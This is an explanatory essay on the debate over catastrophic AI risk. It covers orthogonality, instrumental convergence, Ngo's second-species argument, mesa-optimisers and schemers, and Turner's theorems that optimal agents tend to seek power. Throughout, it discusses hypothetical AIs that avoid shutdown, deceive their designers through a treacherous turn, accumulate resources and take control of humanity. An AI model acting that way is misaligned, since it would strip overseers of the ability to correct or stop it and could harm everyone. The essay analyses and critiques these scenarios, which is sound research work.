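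Müller and Cannon use board games to illustrate the problem. Existing programs play chess and Go far better than any human but threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to look beyond the game. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that realises that it cannot win if it is turned off, that it could bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Defenders of the argument expect the program to have all these thoughts but never to conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this arbitrary. They argue that humans can question and revise their goals, so an intellect greatly superior to ours should be able to do so too.

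The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the program can have all of these thoughts. He asks what standard an AI would use to judge its own goal. A paperclip maximiser that wondered whether to preserve ecosystems instead would have to judge by the goal it already had, so it would find no reason to change and would keep that goal, as Bostrom had argued.

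A paperclip maximiser would change its goal in some unusual cases. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees because this gets it the most paperclips. Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, since even reasoning about one's goals serves some goal.

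### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

A critic might say that Häggström has ignored morality. If some goals really are better than others, a superintelligence should discover this, and the discovery might change what it wants. This objection assumes that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them would compel it to act on them. Häggström calls this set of assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

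The last assumption resembles moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. The philosopher Leonard Dung reports a survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% towards internalism. But he argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that even a strong form of internalism would not protect anyone.

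A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists do not usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say that the professor's statements are not genuine moral judgements because they lack the right connection to motivation. They could also say that an AI that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips is not making a sincere moral judgement, but the AI would still have killed everyone.

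Even an AI that followed objective morality might not spare us. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure. If it does, a superintelligence might have a moral reason to replace human beings with matter arranged to experience pleasure more efficiently.

These replies are a convincing answer to the claim that understanding must produce good motives, but they are less convincing as a prediction about the AI systems that people will build. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not abandon its narrow goal for a worthier one. Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. He now admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of that kind.

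Even if a highly intelligent AI could have a single fixed goal, training may not produce one that does. People do not seem to consult such a goal when they reconsider their lives, and an AI that learned from human writing might resemble them. Dung replies that intelligence and goals could be independent in AI even if they are not in humans, and points to reinforcement learning, which engineers can use to train a system to excel at almost any scored task, even one as pointless as the circling in the boat-racing game.

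That is evidence that competence does not require sensible goals, at least within a game. Dung leaves open whether this also holds for the broad abilities a superintelligence would need. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If this extended to motivation, training might be unlikely to produce an amoral superintelligence, even if one is possible, as the orthogonality thesis says. The risk argument needs such an AI to be reasonably likely.

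### Cegłowski's chain of premises

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had attacked the argument much more broadly in October 2016, in a talk he published as *Superintelligence* on his website, Idle Words. He lists six premises: thinking minds exist, and the brain is an ordinary physical object; many other kinds of mind are possible, including cleverer ones; computers can become much smaller and faster; an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics; and it would want to redesign itself to become cleverer still. He says that accepting all six leads to the conclusion that AI would be disastrous.

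An argument with many premises can be weak even if each premise is plausible. If each of the six had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. Cegłowski gives no such figures, and even a 26% chance of catastrophe would be worrying. He also disputes little in the earlier premises. Most of his objections concern rapid self-improvement, the power of intelligence and the idea that a brilliant mind could have a simple goal.

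His best-known objection is that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, could not talk a cat into a cat carrier. He argues that an AI on a server would also have to get its way by talking, and might understand people no better than we understand cats. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers that people are much easier to persuade than cats, because they respond to reasons, money and blackmail, and that an AI with an internet connection could trade shares, rent computers and hire people to act for it.

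Cegłowski adds that in the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus. MIRI replies that repeated conflicts favour the more intelligent side, as when humans progressed from clubbing rats to using traps, poison and birth control. That progress took a long time, so the example is better evidence that humans would eventually lose to AI than that they would lose suddenly.

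Cegłowski suspects that complex minds have complex motives, so a paperclip maximiser might spend its time writing poems about paperclips. He adds that a very intelligent AI might be unambitious, like his cleverest roommate, who did nothing but lie around, smoke and play *World of Warcraft*. MIRI replies to the poem example that a complex organisation can pursue a simple aim, as a company does when it tries to maximise its value. This shows that a very intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but not that it is likely.

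The roommate objection is harder to dismiss. MIRI accepts that humans are not maximisers and that developers may be able to build AIs with limited ambitions. It does not expect them to do so by default, because companies have no commercial reason to build a lazy AI and because "maximization is easier to specify than laziness". The commercial reason still applies to today's systems, but the second reason assumes that programmers specify what the AI wants, which developers of neural networks do not do.

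Cegłowski also doubts that an AI could repeatedly improve itself. He argues that a surgeon cannot find the part of the brain responsible for surgical skill, operate on it and become a better surgeon, and that a neural network may be just as interconnected as a brain. MIRI points out that software can copy itself, run on more hardware and adopt a faster way of doing its calculations. It also corrects Cegłowski's sixth premise, noting that Bostrom claimed only that self-improvement would be useful for many goals, not that every intelligent machine would want it.

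One of Cegłowski's objections seems to support the view that advanced AI would be catastrophic. He says that people cannot even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of writing a flawless moral code for a machine that keeps rewriting itself. This is a good reason to doubt that the problem has a neat solution, but it does not suggest that the machine would be safe. MIRI agrees that nobody should attempt such a code and recommends looking for limited tasks and designs that tolerate mistakes.

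The rest of the talk is about the people who believe the argument. Cegłowski compares their belief to a religion, with its own god and apocalypse, and calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because no experiment could test it with the technology of the time. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated the comparison to religion with approval almost ten years later. MIRI replies that people could have mocked the Wright brothers in the same way, since most people who thought they could fly were wrong. A resemblance to a cult is weak evidence about whether the believers are right once their reasons can be examined. But MIRI concedes that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem".

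### The objections that survived

MIRI ended its reply with five propositions and said it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if it rejected any of them. The propositions were that an AI can grow in power without growing in benevolence, that more computing ability brings more power, that self-improvement could take weeks rather than years, that companies have strong incentives to build autonomous maximisers, and that empathy is not necessary for general problem-solving. So Cegłowski was right that the case, as MIRI then understood it, depended on several separate claims.

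The coffee robot example refutes the idea that a machine is safe merely because nobody gave it a survival instinct. Häggström and Dung showed that a machine could understand human values perfectly and remain indifferent to them. Critics who rely only on the missing survival instinct, or only on the machine's understanding of human values, have not answered the argument from instrumental convergence.

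LeCun's claim that developers can add safeguards and correct their mistakes survived, but only for systems that cannot or will not resist correction. Mitchell and Cegłowski's example of his roommate both raised doubt about whether the AIs people build will resemble maximisers, and that doubt also survived. Russell and Häggström reasoned correctly about agents with a fixed goal and nothing to weigh against it, but their reasoning cannot show that training will produce such agents.

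## From 2018: the argument from greater capability and unknown goals

Some people who wanted more work on AI risk also doubted Bostrom's version, including Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He gave his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He said that the published case for a catastrophic accident consisted mostly of *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. He added that most of it was older than the boom in neural networks, and that hardly any sceptic had written a detailed reply.

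Garfinkel doubted both that AI would suddenly become much more capable and that engineers would build a highly intelligent machine first and give it a goal afterwards. In 2020, Richard Ngo set out a case for catastrophe that relies on neither idea and is quite different from Bostrom's.

### Without the sudden jump

Garfinkel explained the first doubt in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Many accounts of the danger assume what he calls the "brain in the box" scenario, in which AI changes the world very little for years and then, within perhaps a month or even a day, somebody has a single system about as clever as a person at nearly everything. Writers on AI risk had argued at length about whether such a system would quickly become superintelligent. Garfinkel asked why anyone should expect it to appear so abruptly.

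He thought it more likely that AI would take over more tasks each year, while individual systems gradually became more general. By the time one AI could do everything a human can, many extremely capable systems would already exist. People would probably have seen AIs fail, or deceive their designers, in minor ways before any AI could do so disastrously. AI companies have since released a long series of steadily more general systems, which fits his expectation better than the brain in the box.

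Tom Adamczewski, who had worked at the same institute, showed in 2019 how much of Bostrom's argument depended on the jump. Without it, a decisive strategic advantage would be less likely, and developers could learn by trial and error. The treacherous turn would also be less of a surprise, because AIs too weak to succeed at deception would presumably try it first and get caught.

Adamczewski found that some newer arguments, promoted by Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, no longer relied on a jump in AI capability but kept the concern about misaligned goals. In these arguments, misaligned AIs spread through the economy and human values slowly lose their influence over events. This requires only that AIs in general be far ahead of humans, whereas Bostrom's version requires one AI to be far ahead of all the others.

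If the change is slow, people might correct the AIs' goals in time. One reader commented on Adamczewski's summary that an obvious fault can still be hard to fix, and that a system might remain useful because it was "aligned enough". Another imagined decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help. Either scenario could happen, but neither reader gave much reason to think theirs was likely. Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones.

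Garfinkel had warned in his talk about "justification drift". If a community stays just as worried while its reasons keep changing, it may be rationalising. It is fair to suspect that here, but people also change their reasons when they find and fix a mistake in their argument, so a change of reasons doesn't show whether the new argument is good.

### Goals and abilities develop together

In Garfinkel's version of the paperclip story, the factory owner puts a goal into a machine that is already superintelligent. But in machine learning, engineers usually first decide what feedback to give, and the system then becomes capable by learning from it.

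Garfinkel gives the example of engineers who reward a simulated house-cleaning robot for reducing dust. As the robot improves, it starts throwing out dusty valuables and ripping open cushions for the dust inside. The engineers notice this long before they have a superintelligent dust remover, and nobody would want such a robot. To make one that people would use, they need a better way of conveying what a clean house is, such as rating the robot's behaviour or having it learn from a human cleaner. They therefore have to make some progress on alignment before they have a useful product, and Garfinkel concluded that alignment is less of a race against a deadline than Bostrom's argument suggests.

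He also questioned whether human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a face, yet neural networks learn to recognise faces from examples. This answers the worry about having to define human flourishing in code, but an AI could still understand what people want without caring about it.

Garfinkel conceded that the reassurance is weaker when people cannot easily judge the results. Anyone can see a torn cushion, but the faults of a city plan may not show for decades. An AI trained on experts' ratings might learn to plan cities well, or just to produce plans that experts like. Garfinkel called this an "unhappy valley", where alignment is good enough for people to use the system but not good enough to make it safe. Such an AI has no visibly absurd goal and appears to do its job, but its developers do not know what it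 is really trying to achieve.

### Ngo's "second species"

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, tried to build the case without taking earlier claims for granted. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match humans across a wide range of tasks. Ngo's starting point is that humans control the world more than any other species does because intelligence lets us run complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better at these things and don't want to obey us, humanity might become "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'". The argument has four premises:

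1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned, so that they aim at outcomes people don't want, at the expense of people's own goals.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only a significant chance that all this will happen unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

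Many AIs working together could satisfy the first premise as well as a single brilliant machine could. Once a company has trained one AI, it can run many copies, which can divide up a task, learn from each other and help to train their successors. Ngo therefore pictures self-improvement as AIs doing AI research, whereas earlier writers often pictured one machine rewriting its own code. This makes Cegłowski's objection about the surgeon much weaker, because nobody has to find the part of a network that makes it intelligent to train a better one.

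Ngo supports the second premise by arguing that many kinds of training reward the pursuit of goals, and that a goal learned on small tasks will sometimes grow in scope. An AI trained to raise the profits of a simulated shop might come to pursue profits everywhere, for as long as possible. But it might equally learn to do its assigned task and then stop. Ngo admits that this part of the argument may rely too much on what humans are like. Our species succeeded because it had both intelligence and a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", and AI may not have that drive.

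In her list of counterarguments, published by AI Impacts, Katja Grace describes a related weakness. People expect AI to have goals because goal-directed systems are economically valuable, because training may produce them, or because agents with inconsistent preferences have reason to become more consistent, as Omohundro argued. Grace points out that each reason may support a different kind of "goal-directedness", and that it is unclear whether any of these is the dangerous kind. For example, a company would pay well for an AI that can carry out a year-long project, but that AI need not care about anything that happens after the project ends.

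Ngo supports the third premise by arguing that human desires are complex and that the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. He also thinks that inner alignment could fail even if developers chose the reward well. Bostrom's agent pursues resources as an instrumental goal, because it works out that they would help it. Ngo suggests that resources might be useful in so many training tasks that the AI learns to want them for their own sake, especially if "get more resources" is much simpler to learn than the goal its designers intended. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) puts the conclusion more strongly, arguing that without substantial action such systems will likely pursue goals that are very undesirable for people.

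Ngo argues that whether misaligned AIs would then take control depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly developers restrict them and how well governments and companies cooperate. Even so, he is most confident in the first premise, then this one (the fourth), then the third and then the second, in each case assuming that the earlier premises are true. He is therefore more confident that misaligned AIs with large-scale goals would take control than that AIs will have large-scale goals at all. An AI with unknown but modest goals might do no harm even if it could overpower everyone.

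Ngo thinks people should take the argument seriously even if they doubt parts of it. He uses an analogy from Russell: if a message from space announced that aliens would land within a century, it would be foolish not to prepare, even though the message might be a hoax or the aliens might be friendly. The analogy gives a reason to study the problem but is not evidence that the aliens are hostile. Ngo also warns against applying this reasoning to risks far below 1%, because an estimate that low would suggest that something in the argument was badly confused.

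### Gorillas, elephants and empires

Russell had made the comparison with other species in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. His gorilla problem, quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. Gorillas are stronger than we are, but their survival now depends mostly on human decisions. Hardly anyone hates gorillas, but people want timber and farmland, and gorillas can't stop them from taking it. Someone who knew that humans were far more capable could have seen that gorillas were in danger without knowing what humans wanted.

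Carlsmith uses the comparison when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, and sums it up by saying that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. But he calls it "very far from airtight logic". The comparison generalises from a single species that came to dominate the Earth, and other animals do not fit the pattern. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not rule them, and a calculator's superior skill at arithmetic gives it no power over people. An intelligent agent gains power only if it has the right abilities, the means to use them and some reason to do so, which is why Ngo needs the premise about large-scale goals.

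AI Impacts also suggests that humans owe their power over other animals more to culture than to individual intelligence. A person who grew up alone in a forest would not have much power over gorillas. People have that power because they inherit tools and knowledge from millions of others. This is probably right, but only somewhat reassuring, because AIs also learn from this knowledge and can pass on what they discover to other copies. The importance of culture is still a reason to doubt that one isolated AI could defeat the world by thought alone. The size of the capability gap will depend partly on how much money and machinery people let AIs use, and how freely AIs can work together.

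Another counterargument in the AI Impacts list is that powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually became independent. But colonisers often wanted the labour of the people they ruled, and an AI that could do every job better would not need human workers. Colonised people were also as intelligent as their rulers. The example still shows that a group can lose control without dying out. The gorilla comparison is better evidence that humans would lose control than that they would die out, since gorillas still exist.

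Gorillas had no part in making humans, whereas people train AIs, and this difference may matter more than any of the others. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* asks whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans, given the choice. If they had bred humans for thousands of generations and kept only those who treated orangutans kindly, they would have had much better grounds for confidence, as people have with dogs. Whether those grounds were good enough would depend on whether the breeding had made humans care about orangutans or only made them good at passing the orangutans' tests.

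### Two ways of not knowing an AI's goals

One reason we might not know an AI's goals is that we can't predict them from its training. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors gave this problem its standard formulation in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They describe training as a search for a network that scores well. The search may find a network that itself searches for plans to achieve some objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its objective may differ from the one the engineers used to score it, much as evolution selected humans for reproducing but gave us many other desires.

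Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that machine-learning systems in unfamiliar surroundings usually became incompetent. A self-driving car trained on good roads might veer off an icy one. The concern about mesa-optimisers is that a more sophisticated system would stay competent but turn out to be pursuing a different goal. It might even hide that goal, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Garfinkel said he did not properly understand this idea and that researchers were still working it out.

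An AI's goals can also be unknown because engineers cannot read them in the finished system. If engineers could read them reliably, unpredictable training would matter little, because they could discard every system with bad goals and train another. They would not need to read the goals if training always produced the intended ones. The danger therefore requires both training and inspection to be at least partly unreliable.

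Even an instrument that rarely makes mistakes can approve many bad systems if most training runs produce bad goals. Suppose one run in ten produces good goals, and the instrument approves all the good systems and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 systems, it will approve all 100 good ones and 45 of the 900 bad ones, so 31% of the approved systems will be bad. If half of all runs produced good goals, under 5% of the approved systems would be bad. Engineers who could predict goals fairly well could therefore manage with a much less accurate instrument.

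The argument from powerful black boxes depends mainly on the claim that nobody understands how AI systems work. Grace and colleagues reason that people have mostly developed technology by understanding how it works, that AI is an exception, and that systems nobody understands are more likely to have undesired effects. They also raise two objections. Drug developers rely heavily on trial and error too, often without knowing why a drug works. And the argument implies that AI is riskier than better-understood technologies, but the risk to humanity as a whole could still be very small.

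The second objection is correct, and the argument needs something like Ngo's premises to overcome it. The comparison with drugs is less reassuring. The AI Impacts list also makes it, and notes that patients would often die if researchers did not proceed cautiously. Researchers first give a new drug to a few volunteers, so a mistake harms only a few people. Developers can test an AI on a small scale too, but a small trial would not reveal a treacherous turn.

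In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), AI Impacts also tested which arguments persuade the public. Across four polls, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. Arguments about humans misusing power, dangerous new technologies and the speed of change raised estimates most. The second species argument and the one about competent agents with the wrong goals came next, and the powerful black boxes argument was among the least effective.

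This ranking deserves little weight. The eleventh argument, a control, was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from the bottom for raising people's estimates but third from the top for how compelling people found it. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. The study was, in its authors' words, "small and scrappy".

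### From ignorance to danger

We can't work out how likely a disaster is merely from the fact that nobody can predict or read an AI's goals. If we have no reason to favour any possibility over the others, we could treat them all as equally likely, but the result would depend on how we divide them up. If the possibilities are "friendly" and "hostile", the chance of a friendly AI is one half. If they are a thousand possible goals, of which one is friendly, the chance is one in a thousand, even though nothing about the AI has changed.

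People who expect disaster usually reason from all possible AI systems rather than the ones people are likely to build. Garfinkel quoted a claim from a MIRI talk that most powerful intelligences would radically rearrange their surroundings, since the current arrangement of matter is unlikely to be the best one for their goals. He replied that most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open. The windows of an aeroplane with 100 of them can be open or closed in about 10^30 combinations, and only one has them all closed, but engineers build that one every time. Similarly, most of the preferences a person could have about the atoms in a room would involve tearing up the furniture, yet very few people want to do that. Predicting what people will make therefore requires looking at how they make it.

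Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) made a more technical attack on the claim that training will probably produce "schemers", AIs that behave well in order to gain power later. The counting argument for this claim is that far more goals would give an AI a reason to scheme than would make it behave well sincerely. Belrose and Pope answered that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. A network that has labelled a million photographs correctly could label all other photographs in any way, and nearly all of those ways are wrong, but trained networks still do well on photographs they have never seen.

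Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the settings of a network's numbers that produce each behaviour, rather than the behaviours themselves. Far more settings produce a simple rule than produce a particular jumble of exceptions, so this count correctly predicts that networks will learn. He thought the count could still favour schemers, because an AI with almost any simple long-term goal might behave well as a means to it. His reply keeps the counting argument from being absurd, but it depends on an added claim about which minds training finds easily. Belrose and Pope disputed that claim, and listing possible goals cannot settle it.

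Suppose, for illustration, that 950 of the thousand goals cause visibly bad behaviour during training and that feedback eliminates them. Fifty remain, including the friendly one. If they are equally likely, the chance of a friendly AI has risen from 0.1% to 2%. More of the same feedback would not help, because all fifty lead to the same behaviour in training. For a 50% chance of a friendly AI, training would have to favour the friendly goal 49 times as strongly as each of the others, and for a 99% chance, 4,851 times as strongly.

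Training may well favour some goals that strongly. It already favours some rules over others by enormous factors, or networks would not recognise unfamiliar photographs. Developers also start from human writing, in which concern for people is common and an interest in paperclips is rare. Many slightly different goals might all be tolerable, so "friendly" need not be a single point on the list. Garfinkel thought that an AI that murders people for their atoms would have goals very far from the intended ones. But if training strongly favours simple goals, it could also favour something like gaining resources or pleasing whoever gives the ratings. Someone who says that the danger is high because we know nothing about the AI's goals is assuming something about training and has to defend that assumption.

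### Bensinger's combined argument

Rob Bensinger of MIRI avoided counting friendly and hostile goals in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). His argument is about AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as humans do. Three of its five premises describe what such AI would be like by default, if nobody makes a breakthrough in alignment:

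- **Instrumental pressure:** if the AI understands its situation and does not value human survival for its own sake, it will want to kill all humans if it can.
- **Unloaded values:** the AI will not value human survival for its own sake.
- **High capability:** unless there is a breakthrough in global coordination, developers will soon make the AI capable enough to understand its situation and to kill everyone.

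The other two premises are that neither kind of breakthrough is likely to come in time, and that if neither does, the first three premises make human extinction very likely.

The premise about values is only that the AI will lack one particular concern, not that it will be hostile. That is easier to believe of an AI whose goals nobody reliably chose. The premise about instrumental pressure then explains why an AI without that concern would kill people, which our ignorance of its goals could not explain.

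However, the combined argument is open to objections against either one. An AI that doesn't value human survival for its own sake might still hold back because it dislikes breaking rules or wants only to finish a limited task. LeCun's penalty for harming people would also restrain it if training made it care about the penalty. Bensinger allows for exceptions by calling his premises strong defaults, but the conclusion that extinction is very likely holds only if the exceptions are rare. Someone who accepts the premises about values and capability but doubts the one about instrumental pressure would still expect AIs that could kill everyone and place no value on our survival, but couldn't say whether they would do it.

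## From 2021: theorems that most goals favour keeping options open

Bensinger's premise about instrumental pressure covers any AI that does not value human survival for its own sake. Russell's coffee robot supports a much narrower claim, because it has a single goal and a button that never fails. Proving a claim about goals in general requires exact definitions of an agent, a goal and power, and a way to count goals.

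Benson-Tilsen and Soares, two researchers at MIRI, made an early attempt in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They imagined a universe divided into regions, where an agent can act in each region separately. Some actions use up resources, such as energy or machinery, and others produce them. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total score.

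Suppose nothing that happens in one region affects the agent's score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal plan takes resources from that region if doing so yields more resources than it uses and the surplus lets the agent score higher elsewhere than it otherwise could. The same is true if the agent cares about the region, as long as it loses less there than it gains elsewhere. In their example, the universe consists of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a bit for energy and use the energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It burns nearly every bit in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it cares about, it leaves at most one 0 and turns the others into 1s or burns them. In both cases, anyone who lived in the region and liked the original pattern would lose it.

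These theorems are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares say. The model places the agent outside its universe, so it can represent the agent's survival only crudely. The theorems also apply only to an agent whose goal benefits from extra resources, and they do not establish how many goals benefit.

### Measuring power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner of Oregon State University and four co-authors dropped the assumption about resources and compared goals directly. They wanted to clarify LeCun and Zador's dispute with Russell. They published the final version in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

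They used Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell had used to describe his coffee robot. Here the possible situations form a finite list of states. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects each time it is in that state. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if two steps later. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more discounted reward.

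For example, imagine an agent in an entrance hall with two doors. If it goes through one, it shuts down permanently. The other opens onto a corridor that leads to a laboratory and a library, and the agent must choose one of these rooms and stay there forever.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure, which they write in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is

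POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here *s* is a state and *R* is a reward function. *V* is the optimal value of the state, the largest total discounted reward that an agent with that reward function can expect to collect from there. The formula subtracts *R(s)*, the reward for the state itself, because the agent is already there and has no control over it. *E* is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probabilities. The fraction (1 − γ)/γ converts the total over time into an average per step, because the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

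Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. After shutdown, the agent receives the same reward at every step. This reward is 0.5 on average, so the expected discounted total is 10 × 0.5 = 5. Subtracting the first 0.5 leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a POWER of 0.5. In the corridor, the agent can still choose the room with the higher reward, and the higher of two such rewards is 2/3 on average. The expected total is 0.5 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5. Subtracting the first 0.5 leaves 6, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a POWER of 2/3. If the corridor led to three rooms, its POWER would be 3/4.

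An action seeks POWER compared with another action if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Turner's plain-language account, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, gives the example of a clown who seeks POWER by stealing millions of dollars from organised crime, then loses it by burning the money. POWER also depends on the discount rate. If one flatmate chooses where to buy ice cream today and the other chooses where they will live next year, the first has more power over the near future and the second has more over the distant future.

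### More options, more power

In the theorems, an option is a record of how often the agent would visit each state under some policy, with later visits counting for less. State A has at least as many options as state B if swapping the labels of some pairs of states can turn every option available from B into one available from A.

More options cannot mean more POWER for every possible set of goals. If the agent were certain to want shutdown above everything else, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore took whatever rewards the agent might have and considered every permutation of them, meaning every way of shuffling the same rewards among the states. They proved two main results:

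1. A state with at least as many options as another has at least as much POWER for most permutations.
2. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment that the agent can reach in no other way. If the options after the first action contain a copy of the options after the second, the first is at least as likely to be optimal for most permutations.

Here, "most" means that at least as many permutations strictly favour the larger set of options as strictly favour the smaller one. Permutations that favour neither do not count.

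The proof pairs each permutation of rewards that favours the smaller set with one that favours the larger set, by swapping the smaller set's rewards with those of the matching states in the larger set. Different permutations have different partners, so at least as many permutations favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

However, exact copies are hard to find. In the example, an agent that stays on must spend one step in the corridor, and shutting down has no matching step. Turner and colleagues also proved a version for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. A single step doesn't affect that average, so only the states where these agents end up matter.

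This version covers the entrance hall. Let the rewards for shutdown, the laboratory and the library be 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six orders:

| Shutdown | Laboratory | Library | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on, go to the library |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on, go to the laboratory |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on, go to the library |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on, go to the laboratory |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
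| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |

Staying on is best in four of the six orders because it leads to two of the three possible endings. None of the orders gives the agent a reward for survival itself. If the corridor led to 99 rooms, shutdown would have the highest reward in only one arrangement in a hundred. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game *Pac-Man*, in which being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings available. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring system.

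The advantage depends on how much the agent values later rewards. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing in the corridor. If both are random, each is equally likely to be higher, so the chance that staying on is best falls from two thirds to one half.

The most powerful position is also not always worth reaching, because an agent with a goal eventually has to use its power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first state gives access to three permanent endings, but the second route leads more directly to two of them. For two thirds of reward functions, one of those two endings is the best, so the more powerful state would be a detour.

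### What the count leaves out

The theorems count every permutation of the rewards equally, but designers do not choose rewards by shuffling them. A small penalty was enough to stop the coffee robot from disabling the human. If someone shuffled its rewards, the penalty might fall on standing in an empty kitchen instead, and the robot would press the button again. Nobody is trying to build robots with shuffled rewards, even though there are many more possible robots of that kind than careful ones. Garfinkel's point about aeroplanes with open windows also applies here.

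Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, whatever it would do if someone permuted them. Counting the goals that favour keeping options open would be a good guide to real AI systems if training picked goals more or less at random. So the theorems support the argument from instrumental convergence only when combined with an assumption about how AIs get their goals. Hubinger disagreed with Belrose and Pope about one such assumption.

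The theorems also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues caution that real tasks usually hide some information and that trained systems are rarely optimal. Which actions keep options open also depends on what the agent can do. Turner gives the example of travelling to a randomly chosen point on Earth. Most people would start by driving to the nearest airport, but someone whose private jet could take off from anywhere would have no reason to go there.

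Most importantly for the catastrophe argument, the theorems are about the agent's own options and do not show that it would take anything from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents that care enough about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. An agent might avoid shutdown by disabling its operators or by being useful to them, and the entrance hall example does not show which it would do because it includes no operators.

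### Agents that are not optimal

A year after the conference paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the assumption that the agent is optimal. It calls a decision procedure retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. A setting might be a utility function, a reward function or just a number.

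In their simplest example, Pac-Man chooses between death, a cherry and an apple. As in the entrance hall, death gets the highest value in two of the six ways of assigning three different values. In either case, swapping death's value with the cherry's puts the cherry first, and swapping it with the apple's puts the apple first. The two arrangements that favour death therefore lead to four different ones that favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli proved that, in general, if every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes can be changed into *n* settings that lead to the larger set, with no setting counted twice, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set.

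The procedure does not have to maximise anything. One example takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. Another ignores its settings and picks one of the three outcomes at random, so it survives two thirds of the time and, by this definition, tends to seek power. The theorem is therefore very general, but for the same reason "tends to seek power" implies nothing about the agent's motives. The theorem does not cover a procedure that chooses death whatever its settings.

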